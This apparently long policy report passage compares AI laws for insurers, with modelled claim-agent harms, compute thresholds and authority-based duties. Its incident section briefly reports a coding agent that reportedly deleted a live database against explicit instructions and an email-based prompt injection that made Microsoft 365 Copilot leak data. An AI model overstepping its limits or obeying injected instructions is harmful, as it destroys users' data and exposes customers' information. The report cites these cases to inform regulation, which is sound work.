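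Many other states follow a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, adopted in December 2023. The bulletin explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and states that every insurer using AI should have a written programme for managing it. Much like EIOPA's opinion, it scales the controls to the possible harm to consumers. An insurer should consider what kind of decision the AI supports, how badly a mistake could hurt someone, how much people are involved in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the result, and how much it relies on outside suppliers.

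Under the bulletin, Insurer A would therefore need stronger controls after replacing its scoring model with the agent, despite its size. However, the insurer makes the first assessment of its own risk, as it does under EIOPA's opinion.

### Insurer A in Colorado

If Insurer A were based in Colorado, neither AI act would have much effect on its motor claims. The table also shows the outcome without the special treatment for insurers, which is closer to what a lender or landlord of the same size would face.

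| Use of AI | Insurer A, 2024 act | Insurer B, 2024 act | Both insurers, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides motor claims | Treated as compliant | Treated as compliant | Treated as compliant |
| AI ranks job applicants | Treated as compliant | Treated as compliant | Notice, explanation, correction, human review and records |
| Agent decides motor claims, without the special treatment for insurers | Some duties lifted, if A meets the conditions | All duties | Notice, explanation, correction, human review and records |

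Insurer A has 45 employees, which is under the 2024 limit. Without the special treatment, it would have kept the exemption while it rented a standard agent, but would have lost it if it trained the agent on its own claims files or hired five more full-time employees. Raising the agent's payment authority from EUR 5,000 to EUR 50,000 would not have affected the exemption.

The special treatment of insurers leaves a gap. If Insurer A's agent reads only the policy, the photographs and the repair estimate, it probably uses no external consumer data, so the detailed insurance rules may not apply. The insurer would still count as compliant with the 2026 act, because the 2021 law applies to insurers generally. A driver whose claim the agent refused would then have no right to a human review under the 2026 act, while a tenant refused a lease by a company with 45 employees normally would.

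The draft rules include a confusing example in which an automated system refuses a home insurance claim and the insurer has to explain why. In the example, the act covers the insurer, but the rules don't specify how an insurer would come to be covered. Legislators have also given the insurance commissioner power to write new rules on what insurers must tell customers, and such rules would be the simplest way to close the gap.

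Drivers do have a remedy outside AI law. Colorado lets policyholders sue for twice the benefit, plus legal fees, if their own insurer unreasonably delays or denies payment. If the agent wrongly refused a $3,500 repair claim and a court found the refusal unreasonable, Insurer A could owe $7,000 plus the customer's legal fees. This makes small claims more worthwhile to pursue and gives insurers of any size a reason to check their agents' refusals.

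## How well compute and company size measure capability

Colorado's rules for deployers included no measure of an AI system's capability. Frontier laws use training compute to estimate capability, while many other laws go by company size. Compute and company size are easy to measure, but neither tracks what a model can do as closely as it once did.

### Why legislators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute in detail as a trigger for obligations. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's loss (its error when predicting text) falls fairly predictably as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models are more useful to criminals, and people rely on them more heavily, so their mistakes do more harm. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves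 call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for risk.

They also cite the practical advantages that Toner and Fist, as well as Transformer, saw in compute: developers know it before training, and a high threshold spares small companies. The company that supplies the chips can also confirm the total compute used without seeing the model. One Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 of them about a year.

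Like Transformer, Heim and Koessler wanted to use the threshold only as a first filter, then use tests to determine which precautions a developer had to keep. They thought most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

Heim and Koessler were partly answering Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who in 2024 questioned whether training compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. They accepted that better training methods would weaken the link, but thought this might happen gradually, with regulators updating the threshold along the way. Hooker's warning has held up better, because neither the EU nor California has changed its threshold, and developers have found several ways to get more capability from the same amount of training.

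### More capability from less training

Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, then after *t* years it takes

10^26 / 6^*t*

Training a model as capable as one that just reached the US threshold would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. An equally capable successor would therefore fall below the US threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's upper threshold after about 15 months.

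The compute needed to reach a given capability may fall more slowly for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help mainly at large scale. In one of his hypothetical examples, a technique makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. A sixfold gain measured on the largest runs could therefore be smaller on a small developer's runs.

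Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses its output to train a small one that keeps much of its ability and takes only 5 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler note that a recital of the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate training data, but this adds little. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10^24 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. That raises the small model's total to about 6 × 10^24, still below the Act's 10^25 threshold. The recital doesn't mention the much larger amount of compute used to train the large model.

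Reinforcement learning and other work after the main training run can also bring large gains for little compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this work out when counting training compute. It usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Yet they cited estimates that such improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. California, New York and Illinois count reinforcement learning, but if it adds only 1% to the total, the total barely changes even when the model gets much better.

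### Agents that work for longer

OpenAI's o1 showed that a model can also do better after training by spending more compute on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect in 2026 in *More compute, more capability*. AISI ran frontier models on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. It raised the token limit in steps and recorded how often the agents succeeded, how reliably they did so, and how difficult a task they could complete.

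Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took 50 million. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. A simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

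The institute also estimated the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks that agents could complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Twenty times as many tokens therefore let the models handle tasks about seven times longer, without any extra training. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so a test with a small budget understates both what the latest models can do and how fast models are improving.

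The effect was much weaker elsewhere. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code. A claims agent can check only some of its work. It can recheck its arithmetic and reread the policy, but it doesn't find out right away if it was wrong to refuse a claim, so Insurer A should expect smaller gains than a hacker would get.

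Still, the deployer can often choose the token budget. If a million tokens cost EUR 0.50 (an invented price), Insurer A could give the agent 50 million tokens for each of its 400 hardest claims for EUR 10,000 a year. That might make the agent noticeably better at those claims without changing the model's training compute or the insurer's headcount.

### Too many models and too few

Forecasts suggest that a fixed compute threshold will cover more models over time, even if reaching a given capability takes less compute every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many released models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028.

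| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast starts with the total compute available for AI, which it projects will grow about fourfold a year. It assumes that developers will spend 40% of that compute on training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divides this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The resulting count includes models that the EU won't regulate. Some will be available only in China, for example, and the AI Act might not treat image generators as general-purpose. The count also misses some models that nobody has written much about, because the underlying database contains only notable ones.

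In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post that refers to a clarification on Twitter (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). According to a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic had said in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Many later models apparently became much more capable without passing 10^26 FLOP.

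Kaplan's statement covers most models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest could still be above the threshold. If even one is, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer in California, but SB 53 would still have let it release its models below 10^26 without a transparency report. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of those smaller models.

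Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. This is a reason for some caution about Kumar and Manning's forecast, which relies on public estimates for many companies' models. If those estimates were all twice the true figures, fewer models would have passed each threshold than the forecast assumes.

Even so, the forecast and the disclosure are compatible. As chips get cheaper and investors put in more money, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, including some well behind the leaders. Meanwhile, the leaders learn to do more with each operation. The table illustrates this with two invented models. Its last column gives the compute each model would have needed with 2025 methods, assuming the same sixfold yearly gain.

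| Model | Actual compute | Above 10^25? | Equivalent with 2025 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in 2025 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | 2 × 10^25 |
| Trained in 2027 | 9 × 10^24 | No | 3.2 × 10^26 |

The 2027 model is far more capable, but only the developer of the 2025 model automatically has to evaluate it and report incidents. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors. Lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would cover the newer model, along with dozens of weaker ones. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt the older model but still not cover the newer one.

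Heim and Koessler call the adjusted figure "effective compute" and consider it a better proxy for risk than the raw total. But to calculate it, regulators would have to know how efficient each developer's methods are, which is among the secrets developers most want to keep.

Kaplan's disclosure also weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that compute thresholds are hard to evade. They reasoned that a developer that cut its compute would usually get a less capable and therefore less dangerous model. That is still true if the developer's methods stay the same, but one with better methods can release a frontier model while staying below the threshold, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule.

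### What a company's size reveals

Company size indicates capability better for developers than for deployers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, as in the SB 1047 example, that quarter's spending would have covered nearly 100 such runs. A company with that budget is plainly a leading developer, however little compute any one of its models took. Revenue usually identifies the same companies, except start-ups that rely on investors' money.

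Spending is less useful for deciding which models need attention, because much of the money goes to experiments and to running models for customers, and wealthy developers release weak models as well as strong ones.

A deployer's revenue is a poor measure of its models' capability if small companies can also afford the best models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of performance fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, and games such as chess. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

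At that rate, an AI service that costs a large insurer EUR 1.3 million this year would cost EUR 100,000 next year and under EUR 8,000 the year after. A size test based on what deployers can afford would be outdated before most legislatures could amend it.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Based on more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models, Zhu estimated that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). The price of a completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price for reaching a fixed score, which a buyer gets only by switching to whichever model is cheapest at the time. A buyer who always wants the newest model may see no saving.

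The disagreement hardly matters for Insurer A. If the agent costs EUR 2 a claim, Insurer A pays EUR 16,000 a year and Insurer B pays EUR 1.6 million, which is 0.04% of premiums in each case. Even if the price never fell again, both could afford the same agent, so their premiums would not indicate which model either one uses. Size still indicates how many customers a faulty agent could reach, but this is exposure rather than capability, and a count of claims would measure it more directly.

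### Other ways to measure capability

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the state's yearly review of its definitions must aim for simplicity, early determination, and outside verification. Few alternatives to compute meet all three criteria.

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Reflects better training methods? |
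|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of training compute | Yes | Yes, through the supplier of the chips | No |
| Compute relative to the largest run | Only if the largest run is public | Partly | No |
| Loss after the main training run | Only as a forecast | With access to the model | Yes, but not reinforcement learning |
| Benchmark index | No | Yes, once they can use the model | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No | Yes, if they run the tests | Yes |

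A relative threshold would cover few enough models that a regulator with a small staff could plan for them. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35.

But a relative threshold can release a model that hasn't changed from the rules. Suppose the threshold is 10% of the compute used in the largest training run. If that run took 10^27 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 is covered. If a rival then trains one with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the first model drops out, though it is just as able to help someone build a weapon. Relative thresholds are therefore better for deciding which models a regulator should examine first than for deciding when a developer can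 stop taking precautions.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only when it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike raw compute, loss reflects the efficiency of training methods. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned of drawbacks, in particular that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve science problems.

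An index of benchmark scores would include the effects of reinforcement learning and distillation. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for instance, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no such scale has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale. A one-point rise may be a small improvement in one part of a capability scale and a large one in another.

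This is a serious problem for a rule that covers every model within ten points of the leader, but less so for a fixed cutoff, which only requires that stronger models score higher than weaker ones. In Zhu's results, removing benchmarks whose answers might have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the distances between models enough to move the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points.

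An index can still measure the wrong thing. A high score in mathematics doesn't show that a model can plan a cyberattack or read repair estimates accurately. Direct tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to what legislators care about. Developers have an incentive not to look for these capabilities, but legislators can make the tests compulsory above a compute or spending threshold, as the EU does for its upper tier, and have someone other than the developer run them. In November 2026 a report for California's governor recommended independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

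Independent testers would still need to know how much compute to give the model. If a law imposed extra duties on any model that could complete The Last Ones, an honest tester who stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens would have found every model AISI tried exempt. The law would have to set a minimum budget or require testers to keep raising the budget until the results stopped improving.

Testers are also running short of tests that are hard enough. Developers have used low scores to show that their models lack dangerous capabilities, but a test can't show this once models solve most of it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 models were close to that point on a leading set of long tasks from METR, a research group that evaluates AI. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant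 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Harder tests with bigger token budgets cost more. AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens to do work that takes a person a week, and it doesn't yet know whether cheaper runs can reliably predict the results of expensive ones. That strengthens Transformer's case for a rough first filter. A filter that covered any developer above either a compute threshold or a research-spending threshold would have included Anthropic whether or not its models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

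## Which test follows the harm, and who can prevent it

Even a perfect measure of capability would predict harm poorly. A highly capable agent that only drafts letters for a claims handler to check is less dangerous to customers than a mediocre one that can refuse their claims. An insurer's agent can harm customers, the insurer's solvency, and people who have no contract with the insurer. These harms have different causes, so a test that tracks one may miss another.

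### Harm to customers

For customers, the main danger is a wrongful refusal. The yearly cost is

decisions × error rate × loss per error × share of errors not caught

The table applies this to the four cases, with invented figures. The scoring model makes an error when it flags a valid claim as fraud, and the claims handler catches four out of five of these errors. The agent makes half as many errors, but it decides alone. Only customers' complaints reveal its errors, and they reveal one in five.

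| | A, scoring model | A, agent | B, scoring model | B, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 8,000 | 8,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Loss per error | EUR 3,500 | EUR 3,500 | EUR 3,500 | EUR 3,500 |
| Share not caught | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Harm to customers a year | EUR 112,000 | EUR 224,000 | EUR 11.2 million | EUR 22.4 million |
| Harm per claim | EUR 14 | EUR 28 | EUR 14 | EUR 28 |

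The agent is twice as accurate as the scoring model but does customers twice as much harm, because hardly anyone checks its refusals. With other figures, it could easily do less harm than the scoring model, for example if complaints caught 70% of its errors.

At a 1% error rate, insurer A wrongly refuses 80 claims a year and insurer B wrongly refuses 8,000. Each claimant faces the same risk at either company, and 100 insurers like A do as much harm as one B. A supervisor with time to inspect only one company should choose B. But a law that exempts every company of A's size could leave as much harm unregulated as a law that exempts B.

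The formula treats a loss of EUR 3,500 as equally bad for everyone, including someone who can't get to work without the car. It also doesn't show whether the 80 refusals fell mostly on one ethnic group.

### Harm to the insurer and to outsiders

Wrongful payments threaten the insurer itself. In the worst case, if the agent paid every claim at its EUR 5,000 limit and none was valid, either insurer would lose a full year's premiums, which is EUR 40 million for A. But most claims are valid. If the average claimant is owed EUR 3,500 and the agent pays everyone EUR 5,000, A would overpay by EUR 12 million.

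Even that would take a year. A receives about 32 claims each working day, so if someone checks the payments every evening, A can lose up to EUR 160,000 before anyone notices. If nobody checks for a month, it can lose up to about EUR 3.4 million. A limit per claim does little against a fraudster who gets the agent to pay claims that nobody made, so a cap on total daily payments would work better. The danger to solvency therefore depends mostly on the agent's payment authority and how often someone checks its payments. The insurer's size matters much less, because a larger insurer has more premiums and capital to absorb a larger loss.

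Outsiders are at risk if the agent has tools that reach beyond the insurer's own systems. An agent that can browse the web, run code and email anyone could break into another company's computers or spread a customer's medical records. How much harm it could do depends on what it can do and what it can reach, and a company with 45 employees can give it the same access as one with 4,500.

A deployer's size does affect how often something goes wrong. If the agent had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a serious outside incident on each claim, A's yearly risk would be 0.08% and B's about 8%.

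| Harm to | Insurer's size | Delegated authority | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Total harm grows, but each customer's risk doesn't | Grows as people check fewer decisions | Falls with the error rate, unless the insurer also checks less |
| The insurer's solvency | Losses grow roughly in line with premiums | Grows with payment limits | Could go either way |
| Outsiders | More chances for an incident | Grows with tools and internet access | The worst case gets worse |

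Delegated authority is the only one of the three that increases every kind of harm. Capability matters most for outsiders, and in their case it is a good reason to regulate the model's developer.

### What surveys reveal about small insurers

Good data on how small insurers use AI is scarce. EIOPA's survey of generative AI covered an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to the consultancy iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), so it probably reflects large insurers more than small ones. EIOPA's announcement doesn't break down the results by size.

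From late 2024, regulators in 16 US states ran the survey behind NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, deliberately leaving out most small companies. They surveyed health insurers with more than $250 million in premiums or a significant share of a state's market. Of the 93 that took part, 84% used AI or machine learning. That figure includes the generalised linear models that European actuaries want to keep outside the AI Act. About 55% used components from other companies, another 15% relied entirely on outside products, and only 10% built everything themselves.

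Insurers seem more willing to use AI to help approve requests than to deny them. Among those selling individual health cover, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve treatment in advance, while NAIC puts the share using it to deny such requests at 12%. In *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, lawyers Mitton and Smith (2026) describe European insurers' limited appetite for letting AI agents act alone, particularly with customers. Of the 84 agentic uses that insurers reported to EIOPA, 49 involved dealing with customers, according to DLA Piper, though a few were chatbots that only give information about claims.

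So an insurer of A's size with an agent that refuses claims on its own was probably unusual in early 2026. These surveys can't show how unusual, and they are already old for a technology that changes so quickly.

### What incident records leave out

Ideally, a legislator would compare harm per customer at small and large deployers, as the RAND researchers did with workplace deaths. Public records of AI incidents don't allow this. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists what the main databases record, such as the type of harm, its severity, the sector and the country. None has the deployer's size as a main field. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases also lack activity logs and information about an agent's tools, so it is difficult to work out why an agent failed.

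The databases also depend heavily on journalists. Companies that supplied or used the AI had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*. That study could match incidents only to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and few insurers of A's size do. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats even a database that overcounts some incidents as a likely lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. A newspaper is more likely to notice 8,000 wrongful refusals at B than 80 at A, so a shortage of reports about small insurers is weak evidence that they are safe.

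The registry that Kumar and colleagues built is the most relevant because it concentrates on agents. It contains 487 records, including one from July 2025 in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after people had repeatedly told it to make no changes. In another, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without anyone clicking on it. The Copilot case involved no documented harm to customers, but it is a worrying precedent for a claims agent, which has to read emails and repair estimates from strangers, who could hide an instruction in an estimate.

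Not every failure needs an attacker. The registry has 92 records of failures that nobody provoked, and 87 of them did real harm.

The registry's support for rules based on authority is weaker than it first appears. Among generative systems that acted themselves, harm occurred in 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents, compared with 8% for those that had to ask for approval. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this difference as causal. The group that needed approval has only 25 records, and 23 of them are weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated before any harm was likely. In the full registry, after an adjustment for how incidents came to light, the figures are 45% and 41%. Kumar and colleagues deserve credit for their caution, since their employer sells security products for agents.

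Their data on authority and financial losses was too sparse to use. The registry also excludes older software that decides who is eligible for something, so it can't support a comparison of A's agent with its scoring model. The case for duties based on authority therefore rests on reasoning about how the harm happens, with little statistical support so far.

### When many insurers share a fault

On average, 100 insurers like A cause the same harm as one B, but the timing of that harm may be very different. Suppose every system has a 2% chance each year of a bad update that makes it wrongly refuse 10% of claims. If the 100 insurers use separate systems, about two of them will have a bad update in a typical year, and together those two will refuse 1,600 valid claims. If they all rent the same agent, most years will have no bad update, but about once in 50 years they will refuse 80,000 valid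 claims. Courts and complaints services that can handle 1,600 disputes may not be able to handle 80,000.

Researchers call this sort of dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two firms each want to hire the best person available. Each can use its own rough judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the next candidate on the same ranking, even if the algorithm ranked that person too high. A separate judgement might have caught the mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that both firms can choose the more accurate algorithm and still leave society worse off than before it existed.

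That result doesn't apply directly to motor claims, because a driver can claim only from the insurer that sold the policy. It is more relevant to people looking for cover. Suppose each of three health insurers wrongly rejects 5% of applicants. If all three use the same system, 5,000 people in every 100,000 can't get cover from any of them, compared with about 12 if the insurers' errors are completely independent.

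Real systems will be somewhere in between. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made systems' decisions more uniform, and that the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. A test for group discrimination could therefore miss people whom every system rejects. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model, because much depended on how developers had adapted it. So two vendors that build different claims agents on one model may share fewer errors than 50 insurers that rent the same agent from one vendor.

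Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to critics of monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. They accept that the argument changes if each employer hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Health insurance looks more like that case, since insurers don't usually have a fixed number of policies to sell, so their argument is less reassuring for insurance than for hiring.

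They also note that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. Similarly, the vendor of a faulty agent could repair it for all 100 insurers in an afternoon, if someone notices the fault. In some markets, prices or ratings help people notice. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies freight markets run by AI agents and finds extreme agreement among the agents on the first day, but how long it lasts depends on the market's institutions. Claims handling has much weaker feedback, because most customers rarely claim and can't compare their refusals with anyone else's.

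Small insurers are especially likely to share a system, since few of them can build their own. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives this as one reason for monoculture in general, but large companies share systems too. Over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, use the same résumé-screening service. Size tests don't measure how many exempt insurers depend on one vendor, and neither does Solvency II's 20% cap.

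### The four cases under each law

The table covers motor claims only. "SNCU" is Solvency II's class of small and non-complex undertakings.

| Case | Solvency II | EU AI Act | State frontier laws | Colorado's 2026 act | Do the duties follow the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, scoring model | Lighter SNCU rules | Few duties or none, as the model may not count as AI | None | Treated as compliant | Yes: few duties, little harm |
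| A, agent | Lighter SNCU rules, but EIOPA expects stronger controls | Staff training; customers must know they are dealing with AI | None for A; the model's developer has duties | Treated as compliant | No: harm doubles, with few new binding duties |
| B, scoring model | Full rules | Same as A with this model | None | Treated as compliant | Partly: total harm is large, but each claimant's risk is half that at A with the agent |
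| B, agent | Full rules, and EIOPA expects stronger controls | Same as A with the agent | None for B; the model's developer has duties | Treated as compliant | Partly: B gets more scrutiny for its size, but little more for using the agent |

The worst mismatch is at A when it uses the agent. Claimants there face twice the risk of those at B with the scoring model, yet only B has yearly policy reviews and separate heads of risk and compliance. EIOPA's opinion narrows the gap, but it is only guidance. The state frontier laws are aimed at catastrophes, so they would do better if the last column covered harm to outsiders.

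### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to charge the cost of an accident to the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm they would prevent.

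For an AI agent, the cheapest avoider depends on the part of the harm formula. Suppose the vendor could halve the error rate, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending EUR 1 million a year on better tests. If 50 insurers of A's size rent the agent, that would save their customers EUR 5.6 million. If A paid for the same work alone, it would save its own customers only EUR 112,000. The model's developer has an even larger advantage in fixing weaknesses in the model, since one set of tests can serve every vendor.

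A, however, can reduce the share of errors not caught more cheaply than the developer or the vendor, who don't know A's customers and have no authority to overrule A's decisions. If the agent refuses 800 of A's claims a year, a claims handler could spend 15 minutes on each refusal for about EUR 10,000 in wages. If that cut the share of errors not caught from 80% to 40%, customers would save EUR 112,000.

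Also, only the deployer sets the payment limit. If A cut it from EUR 5,000 to EUR 1,000, the most its agent could pay out in a year without approval would fall from EUR 40 million to EUR 8 million. But if 5,000 claims a year then each needed ten minutes of someone's time, that would take about 830 hours, roughly half a full-time job.

The vendor may be able to protect outsiders at the lowest cost. It can build the agent to reach only the few websites and systems it needs, and A can refuse to connect it to anything else. The developer should still train the model not to attack other people's computers, because some customers will give it too much access.

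These precautions depend on one another. A can't review refusals properly if the vendor's product doesn't record what the agent read and why it refused. So it makes sense to require vendors to provide logs, adjustable limits and an off switch, and deployers to use them.

One problem with relying on the deployer is that A profits from wrongful refusals. It keeps EUR 3,500 each time, so if only one customer in five recovers the money, A still comes out well ahead when it repays just what it owed. Each refusal that comes to light would have to cost A five times as much, or EUR 17,500, to remove the gain. Under Colorado's rule, an insurer owes twice the benefit for an unreasonable refusal, which would bring the expected cost to only 7,000 / 5 = EUR 1,400 per wrongful refusal, plus legal fees. The threat of lawsuits is therefore too weak even if A can easily pay, and weaker still for firms that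 can't pay a judgment. A duty to review refusals doesn't depend on customers discovering the mistake.

### Duties scaled to delegated authority

Legislators could make a deployer's duties depend on what its AI may do without a person's approval. One possible scale for claims handling looks like this:

| What the AI may do alone | Possible duties |
|---|---|
| Advise a person who decides | Keep a list of AI systems; train staff |
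| Pay claims up to a limit | Cap daily payments; keep logs; check a sample of payments |
| Refuse or reduce a claim | Have a person review refusals; offer an appeal to a person |
| Act outside the insurer's own systems | Restrict access to approved sites; test the off switch; tell the supervisor first |

A and B would each move from the first row to the third when they replaced their scoring models with the agent. B would need many more reviewers because it has more refusals.

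Some insurance law already works like this. The Texas Department of Insurance (TDI) reminded companies in its *Commissioners Bulletin B 0003 26* (2026) that state law prohibits utilization review agents, who decide whether treatment is medically necessary, from using AI to make an adverse determination. The prohibition applies to that decision whatever the company's size. TDI also noted that only a licensed person may do certain parts of an insurance adjuster's work, such as investigating losses. This might be a problem for a company that wants an AI agent to handle Texas claims alone.

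The Connecticut Insurance Department addressed its 2024 bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, to every licensed insurer. A new proposal would go further by requiring continual testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and a means of halting unauthorised AI actions, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026). Twelve states also planned to try out a common tool for examining insurers' AI between March and September 2026, according to *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, by the lawyers Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues. Under the pilot plan (NAIC, 2026), supervisors are to spend more of their time on high-risk systems.

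The obvious way to evade such duties is to have a person approve everything the agent decides. A tired claims handler can click "agree" 32 times a day and leave every decision to the agent. Supervisors could look at how often people overrule the agent. If 80 of its 800 refusals are wrong and the reviewer overturns none, the reviewer isn't really checking them. But a low overrule rate may also mean that the agent is rarely wrong, so supervisors would have to recheck some of the claims.

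Human review can also make decisions worse. If A's claims handlers wrongly refuse 3% of claims and the agent only 1%, a rule that requires people to decide every claim would triple the wrongful refusals. A better rule would let the agent pay valid claims by itself and have people review only its refusals. This would keep most of the agent's speed, and reviewers couldn't add any refusals to those the agent had already made.

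Authority is also harder to measure than staff or premiums. An agent may have dozens of permissions, and its deployer can change them in minutes. Companies may split large payments to stay under a limit, as bank customers did with the $10,000 reporting rule. Counting all payments on a claim together would help prevent this. Legislators would still have to accept more disputes about borderline cases than they would with a headcount test.

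### Vendor assurance and shared services

Some of these duties would be wasteful if each small insurer had to meet them alone. One alternative is vendor assurance, in which an independent assessor tests the vendor's product and all of the vendor's customers rely on the result. If the assessment costs EUR 500,000 a year and 50 insurers of A's size split the cost, each pays EUR 10,000, or 10 cents per policy.

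US insurance regulators are moving in this direction. In August 2026 they reviewed comments on a framework that could make vendors document a model's purpose, limitations, validation and performance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The framework covers pricing and underwriting for property and casualty insurance, so it apparently wouldn't apply to a claims agent. The regulators have also proposed a registry of vendors that supply AI models and data to insurers, according to Alston Privacy. A supervisor could use the registry to see that 50 small insurers depended on one agent, and examine that agent before examining any of the insurers.

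But assurance also has a fixed cost, which is hardest on vendors with few customers. If this cost drives them out, more insurers will use the same agent, and a fault in it will do more damage. An assessor also cannot know how each customer will set up the agent. A certificate for an agent with a EUR 1,000 limit is worth little if A raises the limit to EUR 50,000.

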